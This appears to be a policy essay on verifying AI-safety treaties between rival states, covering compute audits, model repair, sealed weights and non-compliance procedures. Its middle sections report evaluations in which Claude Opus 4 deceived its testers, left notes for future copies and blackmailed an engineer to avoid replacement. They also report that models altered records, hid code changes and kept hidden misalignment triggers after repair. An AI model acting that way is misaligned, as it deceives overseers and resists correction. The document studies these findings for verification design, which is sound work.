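State B must also check whether the register is complete. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a comparable task for nuclear inspectors. A state gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a facility, with its type, quantity, form and location. The agency compares the list with its own measurements and looks for anything missing.

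Krawec proposes a similar inventory of data-centre hardware. The states could also account for how that hardware is used. If a data centre's chips could have done 100 million hours of work in three months, and registered runs and other declared work account for 80 million, State A has to explain the other 20 million. This method would be good at exposing a hidden pretraining run, which uses an enormous amount of computation, but much worse at exposing hidden reruns of a short fine-tuning stage, which could be mistaken for small errors in the accounts.

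Krawec rates the hardware inventory as hard to introduce at present because it needs a central body with the power to demand declarations. An agreement between two states would have to create such a body. Even then, the accounts would cover only the data centres the inspectors knew about.

### Repair and the case of Claude Opus 4

Repairing the failed model is usually much cheaper than a new run, so State A will want to try it. Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4 is a well-documented example. Before releasing the model in May 2025, Anthropic asked Apollo Research to test an early version for sabotage and deception.

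Apollo found that this version used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the version, even for internal use. The tests were deliberately provocative, and in most of them the model was told to pursue some goal "at any cost".

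According to the model's system card, Anthropic's staff had noticed much the same behaviour. They thought it came largely from the model's willingness to obey harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that set up a task). They then discovered that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. If a two-condition agreement had covered this model, attestation should have exposed the omission, and the run would not have counted as compliant. But Anthropic did not think the missing data was the only cause, and fixing the behaviour took several kinds of changes to its fine-tuning methods.

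Another fault came from pretraining data that included about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment on deceptive AI, without the prompts that explained the fictional setting. In certain contexts, early versions of the model behaved as if the fiction were true. Anthropic added training that largely removed this behaviour, and concluded that it could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment. Attestation would have confirmed that Anthropic trained on the transcripts as the recipe specified, but only someone looking for the cause of the strange behaviour would have realised that the transcripts were a problem.

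Anthropic released the repaired model without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It judged from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A comment in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the system card overall but calls it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again for the final evaluation. A company may accept its own evidence that a repair has worked, but State B could hardly accept State A's, so the verifier would have to test a repaired model again.

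### Whether repair fixes the fault or hides it

The final Opus 4 still failed some tests badly. In one fictional scenario, the model's input showed that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of trials. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model no other way to avoid replacement.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic went about fixing this. They now think the main cause was a gap in the recipe. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat conversations, which had not taught the model how to behave when using tools and acting on its own. The explanation appeared a year after the release, so two states shouldn't expect to identify the cause of a failure within days.

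One possible repair was to train on situations like those the model had failed. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same family as Opus 4, on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced the misbehaviour rate, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

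A verifier who repeated the original tests would have been impressed by that last figure. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model directly on situations like those in a test may not improve its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such situations, almost never attempted blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. Kutasov and colleagues call the method risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it overall.

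The same work provides the best evidence that repair can succeed. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. These conversations were quite unlike the tests, in which the model itself had to act. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

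In another experiment, using documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic made these measurements on its own models. A later study on its Alignment Science Blog reports progress on the original blackmail tests, but also concerning behaviour by AI agents in new simulated workplaces, including altering records and hiding a code change.

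In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) deliberately fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, which is known to make models behave badly in many unrelated areas. To remove this fault, they then trained the model on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. Afterwards it behaved almost perfectly in standard tests. But when the researchers told it to format each answer as Python code, a format that resembled the insecure training examples, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction.

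In this experiment the repair removed most of the fault, but a verifier could easily miss the small part that remained. Suppose one in a thousand questions in State B's test resembled the coding instruction. A test of 4,603 questions would include about five of them, and a model that failed on 0.41% of such questions would pass all five about 98% of the time.

Diluting bad data with good data left much more misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned in the standard test, but about 22% were misaligned when the coding instruction was added. In a similar experiment, a fifth of the data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when someone mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were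 misaligned when they mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

They also tested inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, hoping that the model won't behave that way without it. They used this on data that normally led GPT-4.1 to adopt a Hitler persona in response to a particular format. Most of the treated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger the behaviour. The treatment failed outright in one of ten training runs, so a repair depends on luck, as the original run did.

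All these experiments used small amounts of fine-tuning, and Dubiński and colleagues call their set-up artificial. They add that the treatments may still be beneficial, as long as developers know that a model can pass a standard test and still have this kind of misalignment.

The two studies are compatible. A repair is more likely to last if it teaches the model something general than if it mainly teaches the model how to behave in the test. A pass alone doesn't show which kind of repair was made.

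Suppose State A in the worked example repairs all 59 failed models, and the repair makes 20 of the 40 unsafe ones safe. If the test catches the other 20 as often as before, 9% of the repaired models that pass will be unsafe. If the repair has instead trained those 20 to look safe, so that the test passes 80% of them, the share rises to 30%. Even if the test still caught unsafe models as often as before, the repair would have to fix about 93% of them for a repaired model that passes to be as likely to be safe as one that passed the first time.

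A repaired model should therefore face a harder test than a new one. State B needs fresh questions about situations that the repair data didn't cover. It also needs prompts that resemble whatever data it suspects of causing the fault, and it can't write those without knowing something about the data. This is another reason for State A to let inspectors search its training set.

State B has to tell State A enough about the failure for State A to find the cause. State B could describe the type of failure, show a few example questions from the test, and stop using those questions in future tests.

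### Retraining rules agreed in advance

Repair also conflicts with the certificate's first condition, because extra training that the recipe doesn't mention departs from the recipe. State B could not certify the repaired model even if the repair worked very well. To allow repair, the states would have to include a repair stage in the recipe from the beginning or amend the recipe together.

The FDA already uses a version of the first option to regulate medical devices in the US. A company that sells AI software for detecting when a hospital patient is becoming unstable, for example, may want to retrain it as new data arrives. The company would normally have to submit a new application to the FDA for each significant change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it plans to make, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The company can then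 make those changes without applying again.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued 2025) describes these plans in detail. The plan specifies how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and it includes acceptance criteria. The company has to keep the test data away from the people developing the model. An acceptable plan for the patient monitor might allow retraining that reduces false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original did.

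Under the 2024 version, if a retrained model fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not make the change. It may test again only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan itself. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), summarizing the 2025 version, explains that a change needs a new application if it cannot meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria. Guiding principles that FDA drew up with British and Canadian regulators also call for ways to stop or reverse a change that misses its performance criteria.

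A company commits no offence by producing a model that fails the test, provided that it records the failure and doesn't release the model. It can't keep adjusting its methods until a model passes, because new methods need new approval.

A medical company loses much less from a failed update than State A would from a failed run. The hospital keeps using the approved version, and the company loses only the improvement, while State A may have no earlier model that does the same job. The company also runs its own tests, and the FDA can rely on legal powers that State B wouldn't have. The plans show that a regulator can set retraining methods and acceptance criteria years before anyone uses them, at least for software with a narrow purpose. A general-purpose model can fail in far more ways, so the rules for its repair stage would have to be less specific. They might limit the type and amount of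 extra training and allow only one attempt.

### What to do with the failed weights

While the investigation continues, somebody has to look after a model that may be dangerous and is certainly valuable. Deleting it could destroy a model that is actually safe, and investigators may need the weights to find out what went wrong. State B also can't be sure that a deletion is complete, because it can watch State A erase one copy without learning whether another exists.

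Sealed storage would let the two states decide later whether to use the model or delete it. They could encrypt the weights, split the key so that neither state could use the model alone, and store the weights in a data centre that both guard. If the model later passed a better test, State A would recover most of its investment. The states could agree to delete the weights after a fixed period, or sooner if the investigation confirmed a severe danger.

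Restricted use suits a model whose failure concerns only certain uses. If it helped would-be hackers too much, for example, State A might run it for a small group of vetted staff behind strong filters. The certificate would have to list the permitted users, the filters and the tools, and State B would need to monitor the data centre to check that the filters stayed in place. Restrictions are a poor answer to a failed alignment audit, because a model that deceives its users might also deceive the vetted staff.

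Suspending the recipe would stop new runs from using it and prompt a review of existing certificates. This affects both states, because each may have certified models that came from the recipe. The UK's nuclear regulator similarly questions how a developer built a system when it finds many faults in the finished system. FDA requires drug makers that confirm a batch failure to investigate any related batches.

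The numbers above support suspending a recipe after its second failure. Suspending after the first would wrongly halt a sound recipe in about one run in 17. Two runs of a sound recipe both fail in about one pair in 290, compared with about one in six for a faulty recipe. If both states use the same recipe, they can combine their failure counts to find a fault sooner. A single failure should be enough to suspend the recipe if investigators trace it to something every run shares, such as bad examples in the agreed data.

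State A will tend to blame the test, but State B may be biased too. If it has deployed models trained with the same recipe, it would rather blame bad luck in State A's run than blame the recipe and cast doubt on its own certificates.

### Failure without fault under the agreement

A compliant run that fails the test should not count as a breach, because the state could not control the result. State A would have to follow the recipe, register its runs and deploy only certified models, and a failed test violates none of these duties. State A would breach the treaty if it deployed the model anyway, hid the run or secretly trained the model further.

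State A has a strong incentive to hide a failed run, because a visible failure delays it and makes its next model look riskier. The agreement therefore has to keep the consequences of an honest failure small and penalize concealment heavily. If inspectors would discover a hidden run one time in five, the penalty has to be more than five times what State A gains by hiding the run. A reasonable penalty would be to withdraw the certificates of every model State A made with that recipe.

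If a training run costs $100 million and 5.9% of runs fail the test, the average loss is $5.9 million per run, of which $1.9 million comes from false alarms. It seems more realistic for each state to bear its own losses, knowing the odds of failure in advance, than for the two to share them through a common fund. There is a case for sharing, since the states agreed on the recipe together, but State B would then be subsidising its rival's AI programme, which its politicians would find hard to defend.

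State B could perhaps pay when an investigation shows that its test was wrong. This would give it a reason to test carefully, but also a reason not to admit mistakes, so someone else would have to decide whether the test was wrong. An appeal panel could include experts from outside both states and have a few weeks to decide, while the weights stayed sealed. It could check the marking, order the fixed set of retests and read the disputed answers. As in the FDA's rules for drugs, it should set aside a failure only if it found a specific error in the test, or if the model passed all the agreed retests and a full investigation turned up nothing.

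The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out ozone-damaging chemicals, is a precedent for handling such cases without blame. *Annex II* (United Nations Environment Programme, 1998) sets out the treaty's procedure for states that miss their obligations. A state that cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts" may report itself and explain the circumstances. A committee of ten member states tries to establish the facts and causes, and looks for an amicable solution. It can gather information inside the country concerned only if that country invites it. The full meeting of members then decides what to do, which can include helping the state to comply.

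A state whose case is under review may take part in the discussion but not in drafting the recommendations. The committee must also protect confidential information. Both rules would suit an AI agreement, in which State A would want to defend its model without revealing how it works.

The procedure appears to have worked. Victor, in *The Early Operation of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, judged after its first six years that it had already contributed significantly to the treaty's effectiveness. The committee was originally temporary, but according to UNEP's *Non-compliance Procedure* the members later voted to make it permanent. The members can also do more than offer help, and a United Nations handbook has a separate annex of measures they might take against non-compliance.

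The committee acts slowly, which would be a problem for AI. It normally meets twice a year, and a complaint can take six months to reach it. The agenda for its 76th meeting, as described by UNEP, included the case of a state that had not reported its licensing system for almost five years. A leading AI model could lose much of its value in just six months, so State A would be tempted to use it without waiting for the committee.

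The ozone committee also draws on many countries, most of which have no stake in a given case. In an agreement between two rivals, excluding the interested parties would leave nobody to decide, so the states would need outsiders they both trusted. The Montreal procedure deals with a state that has fallen short of its obligations, usually over several years, while a failed model may be dangerous from the day State A first uses it. Two states could copy the self-reporting, the search for causes and the offer of help, but they would still have to keep the model out of use until it passed or the appeal panel cleared it, however honest its developer had been.
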